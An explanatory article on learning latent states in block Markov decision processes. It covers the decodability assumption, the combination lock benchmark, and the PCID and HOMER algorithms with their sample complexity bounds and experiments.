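# Learning latent state spaces from rich observations with guarantees

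## What is a block MDP, and what does it mean to learn its latent states?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns to act by trying actions and seeing what follows. The agent often sees far more than it needs. For example, a robot's camera produces images with millions of pixels that rarely repeat, but what the robot should do next may depend only on which room it is in and whether it is holding a key. These two facts make up the latent state, and the images are the observations. Latent state learning tries to recover the state from the observations through interaction alone, without labelled images. The block Markov decision process (block MDP) is a standard model for studying when an algorithm can provably do this with a bounded amount of data.

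### Why an agent cannot treat every image as a state

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. In an episodic MDP, the environment resets after $H$ steps. Each run of $H$ steps is an episode, and $H$ is called the horizon. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the current state and step, and its value is the expected total reward from following it for an episode.

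The learner does not know the transition probabilities. It runs episodes, then stops and returns a policy. The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of this policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The sample complexity is the number of episodes the learner needs to achieve this. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, motivates such guarantees with clinical trials and vehicle controllers, where early mistakes can do harm even if the long-run average is good.

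When the agent can see the state, the sample complexity is well understood. Write $S$ for the number of states and $A$ for the number of actions. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that in the worst case every algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes, if transitions may differ from step to step. Their hard case works like this. The agent waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, then walks down a tree to one of roughly $S$ leaves and takes one of $A$ actions there. Every leaf action is a fair coin flip between a state that pays for the rest of the episode and one that never pays, except that a single combination of moment, leaf and action has slightly better odds. There are about $HSA$ combinations, and they all look alike until the agent tries them.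 Since the good state pays about $H$ in total, an advantage of $\varepsilon$ in value is a bias of only about $\varepsilon/H$ in the coin, and detecting such a bias takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ flips. Multiply the two and the bound comes out.

This argument applies whatever the states are. If the agent treats every distinct image as a separate state, $S$ is the number of possible images, which is already $2^{100}$ for ten-by-ten pictures in pure black and white. A better algorithm won't help much, because the best ones are already close to the bound. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) matched it up to constant factors in some regimes, where earlier methods had matched it up to logarithmic factors. Avoiding this problem requires assuming some structure that relates images to one another.

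### The definition

A block MDP has a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of $S$ latent states, a finite set of actions, and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of observations, which may be infinite. The latent transitions $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, and the emission distribution $q(x \mid s)$ gives the chance that state $s$ produces observation $x$. At step $h$, the environment is in state $s_h$ and draws $x_h$ from $q(\cdot \mid s_h)$. The agent sees $x_h$ but not $s_h$, and picks an action $a_h$. The environment then draws $s_{h+1}$ from $T(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$.

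What makes this a block MDP is one further assumption, decodability:

$$q(x \mid s)\; q(x \mid s') = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } x \text{ and any two different latent states } s, s'.$$

One of the two factors must always be zero, so no observation can come from two different latent states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each latent state. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) explains that the block MDP is named after these blocks. Because the blocks are separate, there is a function $\phi_\star : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{S}$, called the true decoder and unknown to the learner, that maps each observation to the latent state that produced it.

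With the true decoder in hand one can write down how observations follow one another:

$$P(x' \mid x, a) = q\big(x' \mid \phi_\star(x')\big)\; T\big(\phi_\star(x') \mid \phi_\star(x), a\big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current observation and action, so a block MDP is an ordinary MDP over observations. Its observation space is enormous, but a small set of latent states governs its dynamics. Each observation identifies the current latent state, whereas in a general partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), two latent states can produce the same observation, and the agent may need its whole history to work out which state it is in.

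In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) concede that the assumption that each observation identifies its latent state looks strong, but they note that efficient learning is impossible without it if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the latent state. The assumption holds in the visual grid worlds used in experiments, where a screenshot shows the agent's position, but fails when sensor noise makes the observations of two states overlap. A less obvious restriction is that the environment draws each observation afresh given the latent state, so irrelevant parts of the image must vary independently from step to step. A cloud that drifts across the camera's view for several frames violates this restriction unless its position is included in the latent state, which makes $S$ grow quickly.

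### The combination lock

Du and colleagues tested their method on a family of environments that behave like a combination lock, and the lock is small enough to count everything in it. It has $H$ levels, one for each step of the episode, with three latent states per level and four actions. Write $s_{1,h}$, $s_{2,h}$ and $s_{3,h}$ for the states at level $h$. The agent starts in $s_{1,1}$. From $s_{1,h}$, one action leads to $s_{1,h+1}$, another leads to $s_{2,h+1}$, and the remaining two lead to $s_{3,h+1}$. The same goes for $s_{2,h}$, except that different actions may do the work, because Du and colleagues shuffled the action labels at random for every state. The third state is a trap: every action from $s_{3,h}$ leads to $s_{3,h+1}$. Reward comes only at the last level, where two of the four actions pay 1 with probability one half, provided the agent is still in one of the two good states.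 (There is also a stochastic variant, in which the two good actions swap destinations one time in ten.)

At each step, the agent sees only a string of $H+3$ bits. The first three contain a single 1, whose position marks which of the three states the agent is in, and the other $H$ are fresh coin flips. The agent keeps count of the level itself.

When $H = 20$, each of the three codes can appear with any of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ noise patterns, so 3,145,728 different strings can occur. If the level counts as part of the state, the lock has 60 latent states and about 63 million pairs of level and string. Two of the 60 states are never visited, because the agent always starts in $s_{1,1}$. An agent that returns to a latent state in a later episode has less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the same string it saw there before. A method that keeps separate statistics for each string could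 therefore reuse almost nothing it learned in earlier episodes.

Over the lock's 20 levels, the agent can play $4^{20}$ action sequences, about 1.1 trillion. In the deterministic version, $2^{20}$ of them stay in the good states throughout and end with an action that can produce a reward. Random play therefore finds such a sequence about once in a million episodes. Since the sequence produces a reward only half the time, the first reward takes about 2.1 million episodes on average. Near misses don't help the agent, because an episode that goes wrong at level 19 earns nothing, just like one that goes wrong at level 1.

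So the lock would be hard for random play even if the agent could see the latent states, and the noise comes on top of that. The two difficulties also feed each other, a point that Misra and colleagues make about rich observations in general. Learning a decoder takes data from all over the environment, including its far end, while getting to the far end takes deliberate exploration, which is hard without a decoder. (Du and colleagues get round this by working forward one level at a time.)

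### What the learner gets and what it must return

The lock's decoder reads the first three bits, but the learner isn't told this. It is given a decoder class $\Phi$, a set of candidate functions from observations to latent states, and the true decoder is assumed to be in $\Phi$. This assumption is called realizability. In practice, $\Phi$ might be all neural networks of a certain shape, and designers use what they already know about the environment to choose it. The bounds depend on the size of the class through $\log|\Phi|$.

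Suppose the learner knew that the code occupied three of the 23 positions in the string but not which three, or in what order. There would be 10,626 candidate decoders, but $\log|\Phi|$ would be only about 9.3 (natural logarithm). If the learner knew nothing, and $\Phi$ contained every function from the 3,145,728 strings to three states, $\log|\Phi|$ would be about 3.5 million, because it would grow in proportion to the number of possible observations.

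Two results confirm that it makes learning much harder there. Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs*, studied learners that know only that the block structure exists. With $n$ possible observations, preparing for every possible reward function takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ steps of interaction, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ without the blocks. This number still grows with $n$ because the learner has to see an observation several times before it can place it in a block. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also uses clustering, pooling the transition data of observations that seem to share a latent state. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, studied a combination lock with four latent states per level, exponentially many observations, and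 a decoder class containing every assignment that gives each latent state the same number of observations. Almost every observation is new, so the transitions reveal almost nothing about the right actions, and learning takes a number of episodes exponential in $H$, even though the learner may start episodes partway through the lock.

The target for a good algorithm is therefore a sample complexity that is polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log|\Phi|$, with no separate dependence on the size of $\mathcal{X}$. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, state it in this form. (Papers differ on whether $S$ counts all latent states or those at one level, which can shift a bound by a factor of up to $H$.)

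Du and colleagues ask the learner to return a decoder that is right on nearly all the observations each latent state produces, transition estimates close to the true ones, and a set of policies for reaching each state. The first two hold only up to a renaming of the states, because the data don't determine how the states are numbered.

None of this involves reward, which is deliberate. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) sets out reward-free exploration for ordinary MDPs. The agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy from the data it has already collected. In the worst case this takes about $S$ times as much data as learning for one known reward, but the agent can then learn policies for any number of reward functions without exploring further.

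To explore well is to reach every state that an agent can reach, as often as possible. The maximum reaching probability of a latent state is the best that any policy can do:

$$\mu(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{P}^\pi(s), \qquad \mu_{\min} = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mu(s).$$

Here $\mathbb{P}^\pi(s)$ is the probability of visiting $s$ in an episode under policy $\pi$, and the minimum reachability $\mu_{\min}$ is the value of $\mu(s)$ for the hardest state to reach. In the deterministic lock, leaving out the two idle states, every latent state has $\mu(s) = 1$, so $\mu_{\min} = 1$. In the stochastic lock, $\mu_{\min} = 0.9$. High reachability means that a good policy exists for reaching each state, but that policy can still be hard to find. Random play is still in a good state at level 20 in only about one of every 524,000 episodes.

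A policy cover is a set of policies that between them reach every latent state about as well as possible. There are two versions in use. Du and colleagues define an additive one: a set $\Psi$ is an $\varepsilon$-policy cover if for every $s$ some $\pi \in \Psi$ has

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(s) \geq \mu(s) - \varepsilon.$$

The relative version, in the form that Mhammedi and colleagues use, is an $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-policy cover: for every $s$ with $\mu(s) \geq \varepsilon$, some $\pi \in \Psi$ has

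$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(s) \geq \alpha\,\mu(s).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$. For a state that the best policy always reaches, the additive version requires a policy that gets there at least 90% of the time, while the relative version requires only 50%. For a state with $\mu(s) = 0.12$, the relative version is stricter, requiring 6% rather than 2%. Neither version requires anything for states with $\mu(s)$ below 0.1. Misra and colleagues use the relative version with $\varepsilon = 0$, which includes every state, however rare.

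Ignoring rare states is safe if the aim is reward, and Jin and colleagues make the threshold explicit. Suppose the learner writes off every state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $S$ such states at each of $H$ steps, and a visit to one of them can forfeit at most $H$ in reward, so the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/2$. (If the aim is to rule out a rare disaster, the same step looks a good deal less innocent.)

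In the lock example, three policies make a complete cover. One always heads for the first state of the next level, one always heads for the second, and one enters the trap immediately and stays there. Running all three gives data from every latent state. If the reward depends only on the latent state, the learner can then plan in its estimated latent model. If the reward depends on details of the observation, the data are still a good starting point for other learning methods.

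### Where the model came from

Block MDPs were studied before they had that name. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, showed that learning in general POMDPs can take on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even for a learner that only has to compete with policies that ignore the past. They then looked for a class of problems that avoids this lower bound, and their simplest example, "disjoint observations", is the block MDP. The bound for their algorithm does not depend on $|\mathcal{X}|$, but the algorithm needs deterministic transitions. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, dropped that requirement. They measured the difficulty of a problem by the rank of a matrix of prediction errors. In a block MDP, this rank is at most the number of latent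 states, however many observations there are. But their algorithm requires a lot of computation because it has to go through its candidate value functions one by one.

Both of these algorithms work with observations throughout and never identify which latent state the agent is in. Du and colleagues, who named the block MDP, set out to recover the states explicitly.

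## How can latent states be found when nobody labels them?

If observations came labelled with their latent states, learning a decoder would be ordinary supervised learning. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) points out that one regression on well-spread data would then be enough, and that learning without the labels is strictly harder than that regression.

Grouping observations by how they look can fail to recover the latent states, as a small example from Misra and colleagues shows. There are two latent states, and each observation is a string of bits. The first bit gives the state and the rest are coin flips. Suppose an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it, has a code of one bit. Keeping a noise bit is never worse for reconstruction than keeping the state bit, and it is better if one state is more common, because the network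 can then guess the state bit correctly more than half the time. The best code for reconstruction may therefore contain no information about the state. Unlike the noise bits, the state bit depends on what the agent did earlier.

Du and colleagues used this dependence to build an algorithm called PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding). The agent can't directly observe which latent state it has entered, but it has a record of the action it just took. If it can already decode observations from the previous level, it can also identify the latent state in which it took that action. PCID uses this state-action pair as a label for the new observation.

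### The backward probability vector

Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the fraction of episodes in which the agent is in state $s$ at level $h-1$ and takes action $a$. If the agent then arrives in $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from $s$ by way of $a$:

$$b_\nu(s,a \mid s') = \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} T(s' \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\,\nu(\tilde s,\tilde a)}.$$

The backward probability vector $b_\nu(s')$ contains one of these numbers for each pair of previous state and action. With at most $M$ latent states per level and $A$ actions, it has at most $MA$ entries, which add up to 1.

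Suppose level $h-1$ has states $u$ and $v$, level $h$ has states $y$ and $z$, and there are two actions. The agent tries each action 1,000 times in $u$ and 1,000 times in $v$.

| Previous state and action | Episodes | Arrivals in $y$ | Arrivals in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, action 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| $u$, action 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $v$, action 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $v$, action 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

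Of the 2,000 arrivals in $y$, 900 came from $u$ with action 1, so the first entry of its vector is 0.45. The full vectors are

$$b(y) = (0.45,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.05), \qquad b(z) = (0.05,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.45).$$

The learner doesn't have access to the last two columns of the table. The learner has 4,000 observations, possibly all different, each labelled with one of four pairs. A single label is weak evidence of the latent state because an observation labelled "$u$, action 2" is equally likely to come from either state.

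### Why least squares recovers the vector

PCID encodes each pair $(s,a)$ as a vector $e_{(s,a)}$ with a 1 in that pair's position and zeros elsewhere. It then fits a function $g$ from observations to vectors by minimizing the squared error $\|g(x') - e_{(s,a)}\|^2$ over its data. With unlimited data, the best $g$ returns exactly $b_\nu(s')$ on every observation that $s'$ produces.

Fix one observation $x'$ and consider which vector $c$ the function should return for it. Write $m(x')$ for the average of the labels $e_{(s,a)}$ that come with $x'$. Then

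$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|c - e_{(s,a)}\|^2 \mid x'\big] = \|c - m(x')\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|m(x') - e_{(s,a)}\|^2 \mid x'\big].$$

The cross term is zero because $m(x')$ is the mean. The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the best choice is $c = m(x')$. Since the $(s,a)$ entry of the one-hot vector is 1 when the previous pair was $(s,a)$ and 0 otherwise, the entries of $m(x')$ are the probabilities $\mathbb{P}(s,a \mid x')$.

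Decodability now does its work. The observation $x'$ can come from only one latent state $s'$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a \mid x') = \frac{\nu(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a)\,q(x' \mid s')}{\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}\nu(\tilde s,\tilde a)\,T(s' \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\,q(x' \mid s')} = b_\nu(s,a \mid s').$$

The emission probability $q(x' \mid s')$ cancels, so PCID needs no assumption about what the observations look like, except that each one can come from only one latent state. If two latent states could produce $x'$, the result would be a mixture of their vectors.

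The class of functions that PCID searches, $\mathcal{G}$, must also contain the best function. That function first decodes the observation and then looks up a vector for the state, so it is natural to build $\mathcal{G}$ from decoders in $\Phi$ followed by lookup tables. (Du and colleagues assume that $\mathcal{G}$ can match every possible table, which holds in this construction if $\Phi$ contains the true decoder.)

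With finite data, $\mathcal{G}$ lets the learner pool observations it has seen only once each. Du and colleagues show that after $n$ episodes, the average squared error of the fitted vectors is on the order of $\log(|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)/n$.

### One level of the algorithm

PCID assumes that every episode begins in the same latent state, so level 1 needs no decoder. When it gets to level $h$, it already has a decoder for level $h-1$ and a policy for reaching each state there. It then goes through these steps:

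1. The agent picks one of the level $h-1$ policies at random, follows it, and takes a random action. It records the decoded state, the action and the new observation, and repeats this for many episodes.
2. A regression oracle, meaning any routine that solves least-squares problems over $\mathcal{G}$, fits $\hat g$ to these data.
3. The agent runs fresh episodes, and $\hat g$ turns each new observation into a vector. PCID picks any vector as a cluster centre and removes every vector within a distance $\tau$ of it, then picks another from what is left, until none remain. Each centre stands for one discovered latent state.
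4. The decoder for level $h$ assigns an observation to the centre nearest its vector.
5. The agent runs more episodes, decodes both ends of each transition, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
6. For each discovered state, dynamic programming on the estimated transitions finds a policy that reaches it as often as possible.

Distance here is the sum of absolute differences, written $\|\cdot\|_1$.

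In the example, suppose that action 1 in the start state leads to $u$ 80% of the time and to $v$ 20% of the time, and that action 2 does the reverse. The policy for $u$ therefore plays action 1, and the policy for $v$ plays action 2. Choosing between them at random puts the agent in $u$ half the time, which is why the four combinations in the table occur equally often.

The true vectors of $y$ and $z$ are $0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8$ apart. If every fitted vector is within 0.1 of the true one, two vectors from the same state are at most 0.2 apart, and two from different states are at least 0.6 apart. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore gives exactly two clusters. Once each observation is assigned to its cluster, the counts recover the table's transition probabilities.

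To find a policy that reaches $y$, dynamic programming gives $y$ a value of 1 and $z$ a value of 0, and works backwards. From $u$, action 1 reaches $y$ with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.5, so $u$ is worth 0.9. From $v$, action 1 is again better, and $v$ is worth 0.5. In the start state, action 1 is worth $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$, and action 2 is worth $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. So the policy plays action 1 twice and reaches $y$ in 82% of episodes. By symmetry, playing action 2 twice reaches $z$ equally often. These two policies collect the data for level $h+1$.

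Mistakes at one level affect every later one. Suppose each decoder misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon_f$ of any state's observations, and each estimated transition distribution is within $\epsilon_p$ of the true one. Du and colleagues prove that the policy for reaching $s$ succeeds with probability at least $\mu(s) - 2H\epsilon_f - 2H\epsilon_p$, so the errors add up over the episode rather than multiplying. Misclassified states also put wrong labels into the next regression, which makes the vectors that PCID has to tell apart less distinct.

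### When two states have the same backward vector

The clustering step needs the vectors of different states to be different. Du and colleagues therefore assume separability. There must be a margin $\kappa > 0$ such that any two distinct latent states $s'$ and $s''$ at the same level satisfy

$$\|b_\nu(s') - b_\nu(s'')\|_1 \geq \kappa,$$

where $\nu$ is the uniform distribution over previous states and actions. In the example, $\kappa = 0.8$ for level $h$.

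The margin is at most 2, and it is always 2 when transitions are deterministic. If taking $a$ in $s$ always leads to $s'$, then it never leads to a different state $s''$, so wherever the vector for one of these states has a positive entry, the vector for the other has a zero. Each vector's entries sum to 1, so the distance between them is $1 + 1 = 2$.

The lock also has a large margin. If the two good actions swap destinations with probability $\alpha \le 1/2$, the definition of the margin gives $\kappa = 2(1 - 2\alpha)$, which is 2 for the deterministic lock and 1.6 for the stochastic one, where $\alpha = 0.1$.

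At $\alpha = 1/2$, the margin is zero. Each good action leads to $s_{1,h+1}$ or $s_{2,h+1}$ with equal probability, so the two states have identical backward vectors and PCID merges them. But their futures differ, because different actions are good in each. An agent that treats them as one state has to take the same action in both. Each state has two good actions out of four, so at about one level in six the states have no good action in common. At those levels, whatever the agent does, half of the episodes that had so far avoided the trap end up in it.

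Misra and colleagues built a harder version, the "diabolical combination lock", with ten actions and only one safe action per good state. The safe action leads to either good state at the next level with equal probability. PCID failed at every horizon they tried, even with up to 10 million episodes, because it never separated the two good states. It has the same problem at level 1, because the lock starts at random in one of two states and there is no previous action to predict.

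More data or better exploration would not have helped PCID tell the two states apart. Du and colleagues prove that if two backward vectors agree under the uniform distribution, they agree under every distribution. Equal vectors mean proportional transition probabilities, so the agent enters the two states in the same ratio whatever it does. The next transition would distinguish them, but PCID uses only the previous one. The merging is also harmful only because PCID's policies choose actions from decoded states. Misra and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this by choosing actions directly from the observation.

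A different problem arises when the vectors differ only because of a state that the agent rarely visits. Du and colleagues give an example with one action, in which $s_1$ leads to two next states with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and $s_2$ leads to them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Under the uniform distribution, the two backward vectors are about 0.95 apart. If the agent gets to $s_2$ only once in a thousand episodes, the distance falls to about 0.003, since nearly all the data come from $s_1$, which treats the two next states alike. So PCID needs $\mu_{\min}$ to be reasonably large simply to recognize states, even if the rare ones don't matter for reward. (Later methods drop this requirement.)

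### How many episodes PCID needs

Du and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, PCID returns an $\varepsilon$-policy cover containing at most $MH$ policies, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough and that at each level it collects, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$N_{\text{regression}} = \frac{M^4A^4H\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon\,\mu_{\min}^3\,\kappa^2}, \qquad N_{\text{clustering}} = \frac{MA}{\mu_{\min}}, \qquad N_{\text{transitions}} = \frac{M^2AH^2}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

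episodes. The total is $H$ times the sum of these.

The regression term looks arbitrary, but each factor has a source in the proof:

- The hardest state to reach may supply only about $\mu_{\min}/(MA)$ of the data, because the agent has to pick the right policy and then the right action. A small average error can therefore hide an error $MA/\mu_{\min}$ times larger on that state.
- The gap between two vectors can shrink to about $\kappa\mu_{\min}/(MA)$ under the data that the agent actually collects. The regression controls squared error, so this contributes $M^2A^2/(\kappa^2\mu_{\min}^2)$.
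- Converting squared error into a sum of absolute differences over $MA$ entries costs another factor of $MA$.
- The decoder may misread only about $\varepsilon/H$ of the observations, since mistakes add up over $H$ steps. This gives $H/\varepsilon$.
- $\log|\mathcal{G}|$ is the price of choosing among many candidate functions.

The clustering term is the number of episodes needed to see every state at least once. For the transitions, each state-action pair makes up at least about $\mu_{\min}/(MA)$ of the data, and estimating its distribution over $M$ next states to accuracy $\varepsilon/H$ takes about $MH^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

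"Small enough" means that $\varepsilon$ is at most on the order of $\mu_{\min}^3\kappa/(M^4A^3H)$. A user who needs only a rough cover can't choose a larger $\varepsilon$ to reduce the number of episodes, because the labels for the next level would be too inaccurate. The user also has to know something about the margin $\kappa$ beforehand, because the theorem sets the clustering threshold at $\tau = \kappa/(30MA)$. The detailed proof uses $\mu_{\min}$ times that threshold.

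For deterministic transitions, $\kappa = 2$ and $\mu_{\min} = 1$, so both drop out of the bound. Du and colleagues also simplify the algorithm. A fixed sequence of actions always leads to the same latent state, so the agent knows where it is from the sequence it played and needs no decoder along the way. It can also repeat a sequence and average the fitted vectors, so the regression only has to be accurate on average over a state's observations. The total becomes

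$$M^2A^2H\log|\mathcal{G}|$$

episodes, again up to logarithmic factors, and the cover is exact ($\varepsilon = 0$). Finding a near-optimal policy for a reward that depends on the latent state takes about $MAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ more. An earlier algorithm for deterministic problems, by Dann and colleagues, needed on the order of $M^3H^8A/\varepsilon^5$, although the two methods search different kinds of function class, so the comparison is a loose one.

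### The lock experiments

Du and colleagues ran PCID on their combination lock with horizons of up to 50 and compared it with two algorithms that could see the latent state. The first was ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and explores by sometimes acting at random. The second, which they call OracleQ, was Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions. They did not expect PCID to beat OracleQ, because its guarantees are close to the best possible when the states are visible.

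Each algorithm had 100,000 episodes to solve the lock. Du and colleagues counted the lock as solved when the algorithm's running average reward reached 0.25, half of what the best policy earns. They repeated each run 25 times with different random seeds and reported the median solving time for the best hyperparameter setting.

With the bit-string observations, PCID took about five times as many episodes as OracleQ at every horizon. Q-learning could not solve locks with 15 or more levels in the time allowed, even though it saw the states. Given a million episodes, it solved the 15-level lock after 170,000. PCID's solving time grew roughly linearly with $H$ (the fitted exponent was 1.05), much better than the theorem predicts.

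The tested version of PCID differs somewhat from the one in the theorem. It reuses the same episodes for regression, clustering and transition estimates, and replaces the threshold clustering with k-means, a standard method that needs the number of clusters in advance. For the main results, that number was set to three, the true number of states per level. Knowing the exact number is probably not essential, because on the stochastic lock with 20 levels, PCID failed with too few clusters or too few episodes per level, but overestimating either did little harm. The best setting there was three clusters and 300 episodes per level, about 6,000 episodes in all, which is a tiny fraction of what the bound requires.

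They also tried observations that violate decodability. In the Gaussian lock, each observation is a list of $H+3$ real numbers. The first three encode the state as before, and all of them have added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any state could now produce any observation, but the states are still easy to tell apart when $\sigma$ is small. The best possible decoder would confuse two equally likely states less than once in a trillion observations at $\sigma = 0.1$, about once in 5,000 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and about once in 110 at $\sigma = 0.3$.

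With linear functions, PCID did about as well at low noise as on the bit strings and got worse as the noise increased. At $\sigma = 0.3$, it could not solve the stochastic lock with 40 levels in 100,000 episodes. Two-layer neural networks were less robust. They did well at 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.3 they failed with 30 levels, even with deterministic transitions. Errors that built up during learning seem a more likely explanation than unavoidable confusion alone. At one mistake in 110, a policy with the best possible decoder would get through most 40-level episodes without mixing up the two good states, which should be enough for an average reward of 0.25. Du and colleagues found that the neural network version almost always obtained some reward within the 100,000 episodes, so it may have explored well enough but failed to exploit what it found, or it may have needed slightly longer.

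These experiments support the claim that, on problems with a wide margin, PCID can explore where random play can't. They provide less evidence about problems with a narrow margin, since every lock Du and colleagues used has $\kappa$ of at least 1.6.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Using Unsupervised Learning*, reran PCID on the same family of locks with swap probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, repeating each test 50 times. Their own method beat PCID in most cases. On bit-string locks with 20 levels, it found a near-optimal policy in about 80% of runs at swap probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the second of which leaves PCID with no margin. Their method does not need separability or minimum reachability because it makes the assumption PCID was designed to avoid, which is that an unsupervised learner can sort observations into latent states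 by appearance, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. This assumption is reasonable when the observations follow a simple statistical model, as they do in the lock, but Feng and colleagues described proving such a guarantee for autoencoders as an open problem.

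## How do later algorithms explore without assuming that every state is easy to reach?

PCID can fail when two latent states have the same backward vector, and it gives no guarantee when some state is too hard to reach. HOMER, which Misra and colleagues introduced later the same year, overcomes only the first limitation. Both algorithms have trouble with rare states because they explore one level at a time.

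### How errors can build up from level to level

A level-by-level algorithm uses data collected with its policies for earlier levels to learn how to reach the states at level $h$. If those policies miss a state, the algorithm gets no data from it and may also miss every state that can be reached only through it. A gradual decline is just as bad, because if each level's cover were half as good as the previous one, the cover would be about a million times worse after 20 levels.

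Minimum reachability prevents this by letting the learner restore the quality of the cover at every level. Suppose the cover for level $t$ has $N$ policies and reaches every state there at least half as often as possible. An agent that picks one of these policies at random is in state $s$ with probability at least $\mu(s)/(2N)$. No policy gets there more often than $\mu(s)$, so a bad choice of action in $s$ costs any policy at most $2N$ times what it costs on the training data. If the learned choices at each level lose an average of $e$ in reaching probability on those data, a new policy aimed at state $s'$ reaches it with probability at least

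$$\mu(s') - 2NHe.$$

The losses add up over the levels instead of multiplying. But with a total loss of 0.01, a policy may still never reach a target with $\mu(s') = 0.001$. If $\mu_{\min}$ is positive and the learner knows a lower bound on it, the learner can collect enough data to keep the total loss below $\mu_{\min}/2$. The new policy then reaches its target with at least half the maximum possible probability, and the same argument applies at the next level.

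This reasoning fails if even one state is almost unreachable. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* that minimum reachability is a strong assumption that nobody can guarantee or verify.

### HOMER: telling real transitions from fake ones

HOMER groups observations by a property that Misra and colleagues call kinematic inseparability. Two observations $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are kinematically inseparable if they have the same past and the same future:

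$$b_u(x,a \mid x_1') = b_u(x,a \mid x_2') \quad\text{and}\quad P(x'' \mid x_1', a') = P(x'' \mid x_2', a').$$

Here $b_u$ is the backward probability from PCID, now over previous observations rather than decoded states. The first equation must hold for every distribution $u$ that assigns positive probability to each previous observation and action, and the second must hold for every next observation $x''$ and action $a'$.

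The first equation alone is enough for exploration. It means that the agent sees $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ in the same ratio under every policy, as with equal backward vectors in PCID. A policy that reaches one as often as possible therefore also reaches the other as often as possible. The second equation matters for learning a model of the dynamics.

Observations from the same latent state are always inseparable. Observations from different states can also be inseparable, but only when no data could separate those states. For example, we can split one latent state into states A and B by assigning 80% of its observations to A and the rest to B. The new block MDP has one more state but behaves exactly like the old one.

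HOMER learns the groups by turning exploration data into a classification problem. The agent explores as in PCID and collects two independent transitions, $(x_1,a_1,x_1')$ and $(x_2,a_2,x_2')$. Based on a coin flip, HOMER adds either the real transition $(x_1,a_1,x_1')$ with label 1 or the imposter $(x_1,a_1,x_2')$ with label 0 to the dataset. It then fits a regression to predict the label.

Write $\rho(s')$ for the fraction of transitions that end in $s'$. Real and imposter transitions are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives the best prediction for a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$:

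$$f(x,a,x') = \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)}{T(s' \mid s,a) + \rho(s')}.$$

As in PCID, the emission probability of $x'$ cancels. In the earlier example with states $u$, $v$, $y$ and $z$, half of the transitions end in $y$. After action 1 in $u$, the best prediction is $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.64$ for an observation from $y$ and $0.1/0.6 \approx 0.17$ for one from $z$.

The regression can use only predictors with a bottleneck, $w(\phi^F(x), a, \phi^B(x'))$, where $\phi^F$ and $\phi^B$ each sort observations into $N$ classes. Such a predictor can output 0.64 for one next observation and 0.17 for another only if $\phi^B$ puts them in different classes. With unlimited data, any two observations that share a class under $\phi^B$ satisfy the first equation above.

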